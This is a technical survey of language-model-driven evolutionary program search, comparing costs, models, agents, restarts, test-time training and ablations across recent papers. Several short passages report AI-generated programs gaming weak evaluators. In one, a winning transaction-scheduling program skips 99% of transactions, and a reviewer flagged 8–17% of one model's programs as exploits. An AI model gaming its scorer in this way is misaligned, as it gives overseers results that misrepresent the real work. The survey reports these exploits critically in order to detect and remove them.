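Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* requires customers to give each experiment a title, a programming language, limits on run length, and a problem description of up to 5,000 characters, which the service inserts into the prompts. The seed program must contain at least one line of real code between the markers that show what the search may change.

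The seed has to work from the start, so Google Cloud recommends debugging it and the evaluator beforehand with an ordinary coding assistant. The code should also have clear names and short explanations, because messy code makes the search less effective. A nearly optimal seed is a poor choice because it leaves little room for improvement.

AlphaEvolve always maximizes the score the evaluator returns, so a customer who wants a faster program has to submit its running time as a negative number. Google Cloud advises customers to make sure that the same program always gets the same score, and to test the evaluator on deliberately broken programs. A program that runs out of time should receive a very low score and an explanation, or it can hold up the queue.

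These requirements make the strict retargeting test awkward to run on the commercial service. The problem description is compulsory, and Google Cloud intends it as the formal specification of the task. A customer could write one vague enough to cover both the old goal and the new one, but it would have to leave out the expert advice that Georgiev and colleagues found valuable. Changing the goal normally means rewriting the description and the evaluator, and also the seed if the old code cannot produce the kind of solution the new goal requires.

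## Choosing the model and the number of samples

A strong language model costs more per proposal than a weak one, but more of its proposals succeed. The fair way to compare two models is by the cost of each success. If a proposal costs $g$ to generate and $e$ to evaluate, and succeeds with probability $p$, then a success costs on average

$$\frac{g+e}{p}.$$

Feedback changes $p$ during the search, so in practice $1/p$ stands for the average number of proposals per success, counting proposals from failed runs.

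Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve with a strong model and a cheap one on an autocorrelation problem. The goal was to find how small the largest overlap can be when a function slides past its mirror image. The strong model cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token (a token is a word or part of one). Over 50 runs with the cheap model and 20 with the strong one, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls per success. If the calls were similar in length, each success with the strong model cost 7.5 to 15 times as much to generate. Beating the best published bound took only a few dollars of model calls.

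### When evaluation is expensive

The prices in this table are invented, but their ratios resemble those in the experiment. A call costs 20 cents with the strong model and 1 cent with the cheap one. A success takes 1,000 proposals with the strong model and 2,000 with the cheap one, so using the cheap model also doubles the number of evaluations.

| Cost of one evaluation | Cost per success, strong model | Cost per success, cheap model |
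|---|---|---|
| nothing | $200 | $20 |
| 1 cent | $210 | $40 |
| 18 cents | $380 | $380 |
| $1 | $1,200 | $2,020 |
| $10 | $10,200 | $20,020 |

The autocorrelation problem is close to the case in the second row. According to *ThetaEvolve*, AlphaEvolve let each program run for up to 1,000 seconds, which costs about a cent on one rented processor. When each evaluation is a day-long simulation or a laboratory test, the strong model is the cheaper choice.

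The break-even evaluation cost falls quickly as the cheap model needs more calls. If it needed ten times as many calls as the strong model instead of twice as many, the strong model would be cheaper overall once an evaluation cost more than about 1 cent. Georgiev and colleagues report that this ratio of calls tends to be higher on harder problems.

Evaluating fewer proposals also saves resources. In *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads each proposal and decides whether to test or discard it. The system still tests a random 30% of the discarded proposals so that it can learn from those it wrongly discarded. It matched the baseline's scores with 59–82% fewer full evaluations.

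Generation costs can come down too. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) asks the model for several different programs in one call, so that the long prompt is paid for only once. If the prompt and each program cost one unit apiece, five programs cost ten units in separate calls and six in a single call. The system asks for more programs when progress stalls and for fewer when every recent call has improved the archive.

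### When no budget is large enough

A model that costs 20 times less per call can succeed up to 20 times less often without costing more per success, but success rates can differ by far more than that. At one success in a billion proposals, 1-cent calls cost $10 million per success, and a model that never writes the necessary program fails on any budget.

On the Nikodym problem, Georgiev and colleagues' cheap model failed to reach the most elaborate constructions, but this doesn't show whether its success rate was zero or just very low. *ThetaEvolve* gives a clearer case from circle packing. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged a sum of radii of 2.10 after about 307,000 proposals, while one with 8 billion parameters averaged 2.635 after about 33,000, close to the best known sum of 2.636.

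A run of failures is also a poor guide to how much longer to continue. After $n$ independent proposals without a success, any success rate below about $3/n$ is still plausible, in the sense that it would produce such a run at least 5% of the time. Someone who has spent $3,000 without success can therefore be fairly confident only that a success costs more than $1,000 on average.

### From millions of proposals to thousands

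FunSearch and AlphaEvolve make this trade-off in opposite ways. Georgiev and colleagues reprint a comparison in which FunSearch used millions of samples from small models and gained nothing from larger ones, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and benefits from the best models. In terms of the formula, a larger model raised FunSearch's $g$ without raising its $p$.

The prompts are a likely reason why a larger or better model helps AlphaEvolve more than it helped FunSearch. FunSearch's prompts contained so little information about the problem that a larger model could hardly apply its extra knowledge, while AlphaEvolve's prompts contain much more that a better model can use.

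Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that two million proposals in FunSearch cost $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent each. *The Little Scientist* (2026) contrasts those two million proposals with the 2,100 calls its own search took to reach a top-ranked benchmark result. A search of 2,100 calls would cost as much as FunSearch's if each call cost 38 to 67 cents. Models had improved a great deal in the meantime, so the newer search method does not explain the whole drop in calls.

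### Combining models

Georgiev and colleagues also found that a run using only high-end models sometimes did worse than one that occasionally used a cheaper model. They suggest that the cheaper model's ideas, though worse on average, add variety.

A mixture of models can beat its best member if the search builds on earlier proposals. It can't if the samples are independent, because its success rate is then the average of its members' rates. Suppose a solution takes two steps and the archive keeps the first once it is found. Model A finds the first step once in 100 proposals and the second once in 10,000, and model B does the reverse. Either model alone needs about 10,100 proposals, but a search that picks between them at random needs about 400. The mixture is faster here only because each model is better at a different step.

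*DEI* (2026) reports that a mixture of models beat single-model groups with the same budget for all four model families it tested. The mixture had a natural advantage because the experiments used quality-diversity search, which aims for a varied collection of good solutions. But the mixture's solutions also did better on held-out tests, which don't reward variety alone. Mixing is not essential, since *ThetaEvolve* beat AlphaEvolve's circle-packing result with a single 8-billion-parameter model.

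*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) sends about 90% of edits to small models, which adjust one existing program at a time. At intervals, it gives a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, good programs from several distinct groups in the archive and asks for something that belongs to none of those groups. LEVI got the best score on six of seven computer-systems tasks. Most tasks cost $4.50, compared with $15 to $30 for the published runs of other systems with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. LEVI's scores on transaction scheduling and Cloudcast need checking because the evaluators for those tasks have accepted exploits in other studies.

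The published runs also differ from LEVI in their archives and starting programs. Tanveer therefore tested model choice separately, with three runs per version and up to $0.50 per run:

- On transaction scheduling, the small model alone scored 67.4, slightly better than the 64.7 it reached with the larger model's help.
- On scheduling work on cheap cloud machines, both versions finished with similar scores, but the one with the larger model got there sooner.
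- On spreading the parts of a language model across processors, the small model alone stopped at 57.2 in every run, with programs that all had the same structure. With the larger model, the average was 63.9.

The last task resembles the case where $p$ is close to zero. More small edits would probably not have helped, because the small model never proposed the kind of program that scored higher.

The starting programs also mattered. LEVI begins with several deliberately different programs, including weak ones. When Tanveer removed them and used only the small model, the transaction score fell from 68.3 to 62.8. Tanveer concludes that a better search can make up for a weaker model, but cautions that cheap edits mean more evaluations, which is a disadvantage when each evaluation takes hours.

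### Coding agents in place of single calls

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run programs and revise its work over many steps. An agent used as the proposer can find and fix a bug before it submits a program. The extra steps take much more compute per proposal, so fewer proposals fit into a budget.

In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada compared their agent-based system, Vesper, with OpenEvolve, which makes single calls to a language model. Each system had 40 million tokens to pack 26 circles, and its score is the better of two runs.

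| System and model | Programs | Tokens per program | Cost | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.2-Codex | 1,510 | 26,500 | $245 | 2.541 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 1,487 | 26,900 | $27 | 2.481 |
| Vesper, GPT-5.2-Codex | 452 | 89,600 | $391 | 2.636 |
| Vesper, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 110 | 369,600 | $42 | 2.636 |

OpenEvolve still trailed Vesper when it spent the same amount. It spent about $392 testing 4,239 programs from the standard GPT-5.2 model and reached only 2.502. Vesper's cheap model beat that result for about a tenth of the money. Vesper's expensive model was still better value than its cheap one, since it matched AlphaEvolve's result after only about $38.

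Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that thinking more deeply about each program helps more than generating more programs, but their experiment supports using agents more than it supports long thought. An agent can test several drafts before submitting one, so the count of 452 programs leaves out much of the search. In another Vesper run, GPT-5.2-Codex used only 54,200 tokens per program and did just as well.

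The choice of model also affects how often exploits appear, but reports differ on which models produce more of them. In a blog post about LEVI, Tanveer writes that smaller models are more likely to exploit a weak evaluator. Vesper's reviewing agent, however, flagged 8% to 17% of the programs from GPT-5.2-Codex as exploits and none from the cheaper model. The reviewer itself ran on the cheaper model, which may have been worse at recognizing exploits in its own programs.

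In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA ran an agent for much longer. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up attention, a core operation in language models, on NVIDIA's processors. Over seven days it tried more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. The best was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading open-source implementation.

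On three related tasks, the agent beat the strongest of three other search systems by about 31% in the same number of hours. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the agent, but the systems may have cost different amounts to run for those hours.

The agent still needed a separate mechanism to detect when it was stuck and suggest new directions. Without that mechanism, the best program for one task took 34.6 microseconds instead of 18.4. Removing the agent's technical documents raised the time only to 18.8.

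*AgentDiscover* (2026) also lets the agent choose which earlier programs to study. It cites a comparison by Gupta and colleagues in which none of 30 fixed search strategies reliably beat a simple baseline on the same budget. Given that result, it seems less certain that LEVI's gains from a better search strategy would carry over to other problems.

Agents may make it easier to adapt the search to a new goal. For three further kinds of GPU program, Chen and colleagues changed only the test of correctness and speed, leaving the rest of the search procedure as it was. After 24 hours on each, the agent's programs were 10% to 60% faster than versions written by experts. The new goals were close to the old one, however, since all of them involved making a GPU program faster and the technical documents remained useful. An agent with access to the evaluator's code can read the new goal there instead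 of inferring it from scores, but it can also find loopholes more easily.

### Restarts or longer runs

A fixed number of proposals can go into one long run or many short ones. If $q(t)$ is the chance that a run succeeds within $t$ proposals, runs of length $t$ take about $t/q(t)$ proposals per success. Suppose 10% of runs succeed within 50 proposals and 20% within 200. Short runs take 500 proposals per success and long runs take 1,000, so it is better to restart after 50. If only 1% succeeded within 50, short runs would take 5,000 proposals per success, and it would be better to continue to 200.

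In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on the five tasks from their audit. They calculated the expected best score for every combination of fewer or shorter runs from the logs of 40 runs of 200 proposals.

The best split between the number of runs and their length varied widely. With about 800 proposals on the PRISM scheduling task, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 proposals and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. The split made little practical difference on this task, where EvoX averaged 26.254 with one full run and 26.256 with forty.

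Restarts mattered much more on Cloudcast. EvoX's score rose by about half, from the lowest of the three methods with one run to the highest with forty. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX with forty, though only narrowly.

AdaEvolve's best split on transaction scheduling, 38 runs of 40 proposals, is not a useful guide, because the winning program used the exploit that skips 99% of the transactions. The rankings at forty runs are also less reliable than they look, because each depends only on the best of the forty runs, and one lucky run can decide it.

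Oved and colleagues recommend doing several runs and choosing their length separately for each task and method. They cannot predict the best split between the number of runs and their length without first running the experiments.

Runs can also share results while running. On the autocorrelation problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that 20 parallel threads reached a record sooner than 2 but used more model calls in total. Chen and colleagues compared eight separate agents with eight that exchanged programs every four hours. Given the same processor time, sharing produced programs that ran 4% to 13% faster than the best from the separate agents.

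### Training the proposer during the search

The methods so far keep the model's weights fixed. A search can also train the model as it runs, using reinforcement learning with the evaluator's score as the reward. The model then writes high-scoring programs more often, which raises $p$.

*ThetaEvolve* trains small open models during the search. At each step, it draws 32 parents from the archive and has the model write 16 new programs from each. It then evaluates all 512 programs, adds them to the archive and updates the model's weights. A penalty for copying earlier programs keeps the model from repeating a known good answer.

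Training improved the average score over three runs on every task when the trained and untrained models had the same number of steps. The trained model also beat an untrained one that had more steps, except on a matrix problem, where the smaller model averaged 0.481 after 100 steps with training and 0.492 after 300 steps without it. On circle packing, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 2.35 after 200 steps with training and 2.10 after 600 steps without it. On another autocorrelation problem, where lower is better, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 1.521 after 65 steps with training and 1.549 after 100 steps without it.

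The larger model beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing both with and without training, so that record did not depend on training. It set its other record, on the first autocorrelation problem, by slightly improving AlphaEvolve's solution. Without that starting point, it reached 1.5068, which is worse than AlphaEvolve's 1.5032 (lower is better).

TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues describe in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), changes what the training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a search needs only one excellent program. For each prompt, TTT-Discover maximizes

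$$J_\beta=\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where $R$ is a proposal's score and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the best ones. Suppose one proposer always scores 0.5, while another scores 0.9 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, but with $\beta=20$ the first gets $J_\beta=10$ and the second gets 15.7. The method also penalizes the model for moving too far from its original weights.

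TTT-Discover used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to set records on Erdős' minimum overlap problem and an autocorrelation inequality, and to produce GPU programs up to twice as fast as earlier ones. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars. Model size still mattered after training. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists TTT-Discover's scores on three mathematical problems, and the method did better with gpt-oss-120b than with an 8-billion-parameter model on all of them.

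Training needs a graded score even more than ordinary search does. TTT-Discover gives each proposal the weight

$$w=\frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]}$$

and makes proposals with weights above 1 more likely. If every proposal fails and scores zero, every weight is exactly 1 and the scores teach the model nothing. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, in *Test-Time Self-Distillation*, likewise say that earlier methods of this kind fail on tasks with only pass-or-fail rewards.

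Too much training can make the proposals too alike. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that results on its programming tasks peaked after one or two training steps. TTT-Discover uses about 50 steps and 25,600 proposals, but with safeguards that the other experiments lacked. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* notes that TTT-Discover was not compared with independent sampling using the same amount of computation.

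*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) tested a method designed to preserve variety. On the Erdős problem, the method kept entropy, a measure of variety, at 1.62 bits, compared with 0.67 under ordinary training, but the extra variety did not raise the best score.

### Retargeting a trained proposer

If the model's weights are frozen, clearing the archive and changing the prompt removes the old goal. If the model was trained on the old goal, it will still tend to write programs for that goal after these changes. If training has cut the chance of sampling a useful program for the new goal from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, finding one takes 100 times as many samples on average.

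In the one direct test of transfer, *ThetaEvolve* took the 1.5-billion-parameter model after 150 steps of training on circle packing and used it on other problems without further training. The trained model did better on average than the original and often matched models trained on those problems, so it had apparently learned something general about improving programs.

Learning to submit edits in the right format probably doesn't explain the improvement, because another copy of the model, rewarded only for correct formatting, did no better than the untrained model. But every problem in the study involved finding a better mathematical object, with the same kind of search and the same form of edit. *ThetaEvolve* did not try the harder test of a new goal for which the habits learned in training are harmful.

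The simplest precaution is to keep a copy of the original weights. A short trial with both versions would show which needs fewer proposals on the new goal. If the original does better, retargeting includes training it again. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* proposes to avoid this by keeping the weights fixed and storing what the search learns in a separate memory, which a user could erase when the goal changes.

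## Replacing the language model with something weaker

Researchers can measure how much a language model contributes to a search by replacing it with a weaker model, or with no model, and leaving everything else unchanged. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did both with FunSearch. They tested it on constructing a symmetric admissible set in 15 dimensions in which every vector has ten nonzero entries. A full-size set has 3,003 vectors.

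Each proposer was tested in five runs of the search. Codey, FunSearch's usual model, found a full-size set in two of them. StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, never did, although its best sets were large enough to beat the previous lower bound on how fast cap sets grow. Hand-written mutation rules, which use no language model, did worst. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 vectors short of full size and had stopped improving.

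The difference between the two models may be chance. If they were equally good and two of their ten runs succeeded, both successes would come from Codey about one time in five. The difference between Codey and the random mutations is more convincing, because the mutations had many more attempts and had stopped improving.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that the random mutations, although they needed hand-tuning, did better than expected. They found a set 240 vectors short of full size, which is 92% complete, and the team credits this to the other parts of FunSearch, such as the skeleton and the evolutionary loop. The skeleton was especially helpful because it already contained the symmetry that Ellenberg had noticed. The test therefore measures what the model adds after a person has made the problem much smaller.

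### The gap in bits

If a proposer succeeds with probability $p$ per proposal and its replacement succeeds with probability $p_0$, the proposer's advantage in bits is

$$\log_2\frac{p}{p_0}.$$

Codey generated at most about 12.5 million programs across five runs and succeeded twice, or about once per 6 million. Random mutation had no success in 50 million programs. If it had succeeded on the next one, Codey's success rate per program would have been about eight times as high, an advantage of 3 bits.

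This is a rough lower bound based on little data. Fifty million failures are compatible with a success rate of one in 17 million, which would reduce the advantage to 1.4 bits. But the true advantage is probably much higher than 3 bits, because the random runs had plateaued. If the mutation rules could never produce the right function, the advantage would be infinite.

The figure also depends on the replacement, since cruder mutation rules would have made Codey look better. Because the search uses feedback, the 3 bits measure how Codey performed with this particular skeleton and archive, and would not carry over to another problem.

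### Smaller models in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve ran a milder version of the test on matrix multiplication, replacing its usual mixture of Gemini models with a single small one and averaging three runs for each target. The small model did significantly worse on the same computing budget. The paper also tested removing other parts of the system on the problem of placing spheres around a central one, but did not try the small model there.

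This result fits the earlier evidence that AlphaEvolve benefits from stronger models. However, the change removed the mixture as well as the larger model, so some of the loss may come from less varied proposals. The small model could still write competent code, so the test does not show how AlphaEvolve would do with random edits.

Swapping the model for a whole run has another drawback. The two archives soon differ, and from then on the two models are improving different programs. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, describe a tool that avoids this by replaying a single step. It takes a saved prompt that led to an improvement, sends it ten times to the original model or to another one, and records how often the new programs run and how well they score. (The tool can also retune the numbers in an evolved program with Bayesian optimization,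 a classical method.)

### Random edits on an easy task

In *AutoTuneBench*, Chen (2026) replaced the language model in a search for faster GPU code with a random choice among five edits, such as reordering an operation's inputs or swapping several operations for one ready-made "fused" routine. Each run had 20 proposals.

The random proposer's best program took 2.47 milliseconds, compared with 2.48 and 2.50 for the best programs from two runs with a language model. But only 3 of the random proposer's 20 proposals were usable, compared with 11 and 14 in the language model's runs. A proposal was usable if the edit applied, the program built and the evaluator could score it.

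The proposers probably tied in speed because the task was too easy to separate them. Any competent first proposal reached the speed limit, and a person had put the winning edit on the list. Chen attributes the tie to luck, because the random proposer drew the fused routine on its first attempt, a one-in-five chance. Luck explains how early the routine came up, but the chance of drawing it at least once in 20 attempts is 99%.

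Chen repeated the random control on a task with more room for improvement, and 10 of 20 proposals were usable. The language model had 11 on the easier task, so the share of usable proposals seems to depend heavily on how well the list of edits suits the code. Such a control is most informative when the task has room for improvement and the list does not already contain the answer.

### Classical optimizers

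A classical optimizer is a stronger baseline than random edits because it learns from the scores. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with classical optimizers at choosing the settings for training a small language model. It scored each result in bits per byte, which is lower when the trained model predicts text better. The original settings scored about 0.991.

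Some methods could change only 14 settings, such as the learning rates and the number of layers, while others could rewrite the training code. Each method had three runs of 24 hours of GPU time each, not counting the time the language models took to write proposals.

| Proposer | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| TPE (classical) | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES (classical) | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
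| Random sampling | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | training code | 0.9910 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | training code | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | training code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

With only the 14 settings to change, the language model did worse than random sampling and barely moved from the settings it started with. Two other methods that use a language model proposed larger changes, but 48% and 61% of their trials ran out of memory, about the same as the 56% for random sampling. Although their prompts listed the earlier trials, the models did not learn which settings were too large. TPE, which keeps a statistical record of where good results came from, ran out of memory in only 11% of its trials.

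Letting the models rewrite the code helped the larger ones but not the smallest. Ferreira and colleagues say that even Opus fell short of TPE, but the difference of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the variation between runs, so the two effectively tied.

When a person has already reduced a problem to a short list of numbers, a classical optimizer may be the better proposer. It also passes the retargeting test more easily, because it contains no knowledge of the old goal that could interfere. But it cannot write new code, and someone has to choose the settings and their ranges. Ferreira and colleagues extracted the 14 settings from the training code automatically and set the ranges by hand.

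The best result came from Centaur, which combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES makes most of the proposals, but on 30% of trials the language model receives the optimizer's internal state and may override its suggestion. In one case, the language model changed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. It also chose an attention pattern that uses less memory. CMA-ES starts with no information about hardware or memory use and adjusts its proposals using only the scores.

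On average, the model's proposals were no better than the optimizer's. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined most closely, the model's proposals made up 32% of trials and 25% of improvements. When the 27-billion-parameter model was used for 80% of the trials, the score worsened to 0.9902. These results come from one task and very few runs, so the methods could rank differently on another task.

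### Measuring a prior against random text

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra et al., 2025) compares a language model with a far weaker baseline, random typing. If the right program has $L$ characters from an alphabet of $|\Sigma|$ symbols, random typing would need about $|\Sigma|^L$ attempts to produce it, while a proposer that writes a good program with probability $p$ needs about $1/p$.

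Typing a specific 100-character program at random, with 128 possible symbols, would take 2⁷⁰⁰ attempts. A model that writes the program one time in five has an advantage of about 698 bits over random typing. By the same formula, Codey's advantage was only about 3 bits, because it was measured against FunSearch's mutation rules, which are a much stronger baseline. The rules start from working code and edit it according to Python's grammar, whereas almost no random text is a program.

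Singhal and colleagues tested how well this works on 13 tasks, each with a hidden rule that sorts inputs into two classes. The proposer received 100 labelled examples and wrote up to five programs, with no feedback between them. They kept the program with the fewest errors on another 100 examples. This is independent sampling without an archive, so the results depend on the proposer and the choice among up to five programs.

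With GPT-5 Thinking as the proposer, the method found rules with perfect test accuracy on ten tasks. One task was to recognize 100-digit prime numbers, on which a genetic algorithm scored 52%, barely better than guessing. Weaker models lost most of this advantage. DeepSeek-Coder, with 33 billion parameters, got a perfect score on one task, determining whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, but was close to guessing on nearly all the others.

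However, the count of five proposals understates the amount of search, because GPT-5 could run code and test its ideas before submitting a program. Without those tools, it scored 53% on prime numbers and got a perfect score on only one task. Much of what looked like the model's prior was therefore search within each proposal.

### Remembering the answer or finding it

A weaker replacement usually has less skill and less knowledge than the original model, so swapping models cannot show whether the original worked out a good program or recalled one from its training data. A user who only wants a good program may not care which happened, but the distinction matters for retargeting, because recalling a published solution to the old goal does not help with a new goal that has none.

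A result that beats every published one is the simplest evidence that the model did not recall it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues make this argument for FunSearch's records, and it also applies to the problems on which AlphaEvolve beat the best known solution. AlphaEvolve only matched the best known solution on a larger number of problems, and for those the model may have seen the solution or a description of how to build it.

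A record-setting result can still contain known elements. FunSearch's cap set in 8 dimensions shares some properties with the Hill cap, an optimal set of 112 vectors in 6 dimensions that mathematicians already knew. On matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve's edits added techniques of a kind common in machine-learning code: a standard training method called AdamW, random noise, a cosine schedule, and a penalty that pushes numbers towards whole and half values. The search still took 15 rounds of edits to find a combination that worked, but a model that had never seen such techniques would have had much more to discover.

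A model's knowledge cut-off, the date its training data end, can rule out recall of later results. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 models with a cut-off of January 2025, several months before AlphaEvolve's results came out. One of their problems was to arrange points to minimize the ratio of the largest distance between them to the smallest. All three of their methods reached 12.88923, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 12.88926, so the models could not have copied the answer from AlphaEvolve's paper.

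A training cut-off that predates a result doesn't prevent the model from having seen earlier work, including the ideas behind that result. It also stops being a safeguard when researchers move to newer models. A model trained in 2026 may well have seen AlphaEvolve's constructions, so its success on the same problems would be harder to interpret.

New problems can test whether the search depends on the language model having seen the target before. *Automatic Design of Optimization Test Problems with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for programs that reproduce the features of a target mathematical function. It compares results on 24 well-known test functions with results on 24 new hybrid ones. The search matched the new function more closely in about 42% of comparisons, so it did not depend on having seen the exact target. But the targets differ in difficulty, and a hybrid may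 still have familiar parts.

Altering a known problem gives a closer comparison because most of the difficulty stays the same. Singhal and colleagues changed the prime-number task so that the label depended on whether the input plus 47 was prime. The models could still test for primes, but they had to infer the shift from the examples. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 100% to 68.1%. Both stayed above 50%, so they were not just applying the familiar rule, but neither reliably found the exact new one.

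In another test, Singhal and colleagues rescaled and shifted every column of some public datasets so that the model could not easily recognize them. The method did about as well as standard statistical methods, which shows that it can work without recognizing the data. They did not run it on the original data, so it is unknown how much recognizing the data would help, if at all.

A proposer can also have the right knowledge and fail to use it. One of the 13 tasks took its labels from SHA-256, a scrambling function that Python programs can call from a standard library. Every method did about as well as guessing. A short program would have solved the task, but SHA-256's output looks random, so there was no way to tell from the examples which program to write. An evaluator that returns only scores can likewise leave a proposer with no sign that its knowledge applies.

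In some fields, researchers can measure recall directly by looking up proposals in a database. *LLEMA* (2025), a paper on searching for new materials, checked proposed compounds against the Materials Project, a public database. When the model received only the task, almost 100% of its proposals for one class of insulating materials were already in the database. The rate of duplicates remained high when the model also received feedback and a memory of earlier candidates, but evolution with several islands lowered it. This check finds only part of what the model recalls, because a compound missing from the database may still appear in a paper in the model's training data.

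Someone could test the mortality search at Old Dominion University by running it on death rates generated from an invented formula as complex as the Kannisto model. If the search recovered the Kannisto model from real data but failed to recover the invented formula, recall would be the more likely explanation for the original success.

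## Comparing evolution with repeated sampling

Researchers measure the language model's contribution by replacing it, and the search's contribution by keeping the model but removing the feedback. In this independent sampling, the model sees no scores or earlier programs, and the evaluator is used only to pick the best program at the end. If independent sampling does as well as the full search, the model could already write equally good programs without feedback, and the evaluator was needed only to select the best one. If the full search does much better, the evaluator's feedback has changed what the model writes.

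### Removing parts of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed one part of FunSearch at a time and tried to build the same 15-dimensional admissible set as in their comparison of models. Each version had five runs of about 2.5 million programs. The complete system found a full-size set in two runs, and a version that showed the model one earlier function instead of two succeeded in one run. Versions with a single island, without the skeleton, or without evolution never found a full-size set.

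Two successes against none could easily be luck. The average size of the sets is better evidence, and on that measure the skeleton and evolution mattered most. The search still found large sets with a single island.

The version without evolution used the same uninformative starting prompt for every sample, so the model had almost no information about what a good function should do. In the complete system, the model got that information from the functions that survived selection. The comparison is strong evidence that an evaluator can steer a search, but it is a harsh test of independent sampling, because a person who wanted good samples would describe the problem in the prompt.

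AlphaEvolve's developers ran similar tests with a system whose prompts do describe the problem. They tried one version that always edits the initial program and another with no added context in the prompt, both on matrix multiplication and on placing spheres around a central one. For matrix multiplication, they also tried a version that could change only the loss function, which measures a candidate's error, instead of the whole file. With the same computing budget, every version did worse than the complete system on average over three runs per target.

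The sphere result may exaggerate how much feedback helps the language model, because in search mode, a version that always returns to the initial program may also lose the best arrangement found so far, and with it the progress from ordinary computation.

### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods, independent sampling and conditioned sampling, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, the same minimal prompts and a budget of $20 per problem. Conditioned sampling generates 20 programs per round and shows the model three programs from the previous round, chosen at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of score. After ten rounds, it starts again from nothing.

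| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
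| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn problem | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres in 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied with it on two and lost on five. Conditioned sampling beat it on four and tied on two. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The results show that the simpler methods are competitive with ShinkaEvolve, but not that they are better.

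Independent sampling drew at most 2,000 programs per problem, so choosing the best one added at most 11 bits of information. On the problems where that was enough to match ShinkaEvolve, Gemini already had a reasonable chance of writing a program that good.

Conditioned sampling chooses three programs to show the model without using their scores, but it includes the scores in the prompt, so the model can identify the best of the three. The model can also combine them. On the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle placed so that no three of them form a very small triangle, conditioned sampling raised the result from 0.0334 to 0.0365, matching AlphaEvolve.

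### Contests and machine learning

Gideoni and colleagues ran the same comparison on ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a benchmark of hard optimization problems that scores programs on the quality of their solutions. Each method wrote 50 programs per task. Both simpler methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten tasks. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve wastes some of its 50 programs on partial edits, or that writing programs one at a time commits it to a poor direction early. Improvements also have little time to accumulate over 50 programs.

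Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a search system built for machine-learning competitions, on two of ten such competitions from the website Kaggle. Conditioned sampling did so on six. Each method had 24 hours and one graphics processor per competition.

Even independent sampling needed some feedback. Gemini's first drafts almost never ran, because of details in the data that the competition's description didn't mention, so Gideoni and colleagues let the model read the errors and repair each program until it worked. Seeing earlier programs apparently helped the model improve them, but selecting parents by score was not necessary to compete with AIDE.

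### Paying for both sides in tokens

Researchers often compare evolution with independent sampling at an equal number of proposals. Oved and colleagues argue that this favours evolution, which uses more tokens per proposal because its prompts contain the program being edited and part of the archive, both of which grow during a run. In their 600 runs, an evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000, an average ratio of about six. They drew 8,000 independent samples per task, removed the scorer exploits they had found, and compared the best scores at equal token use.

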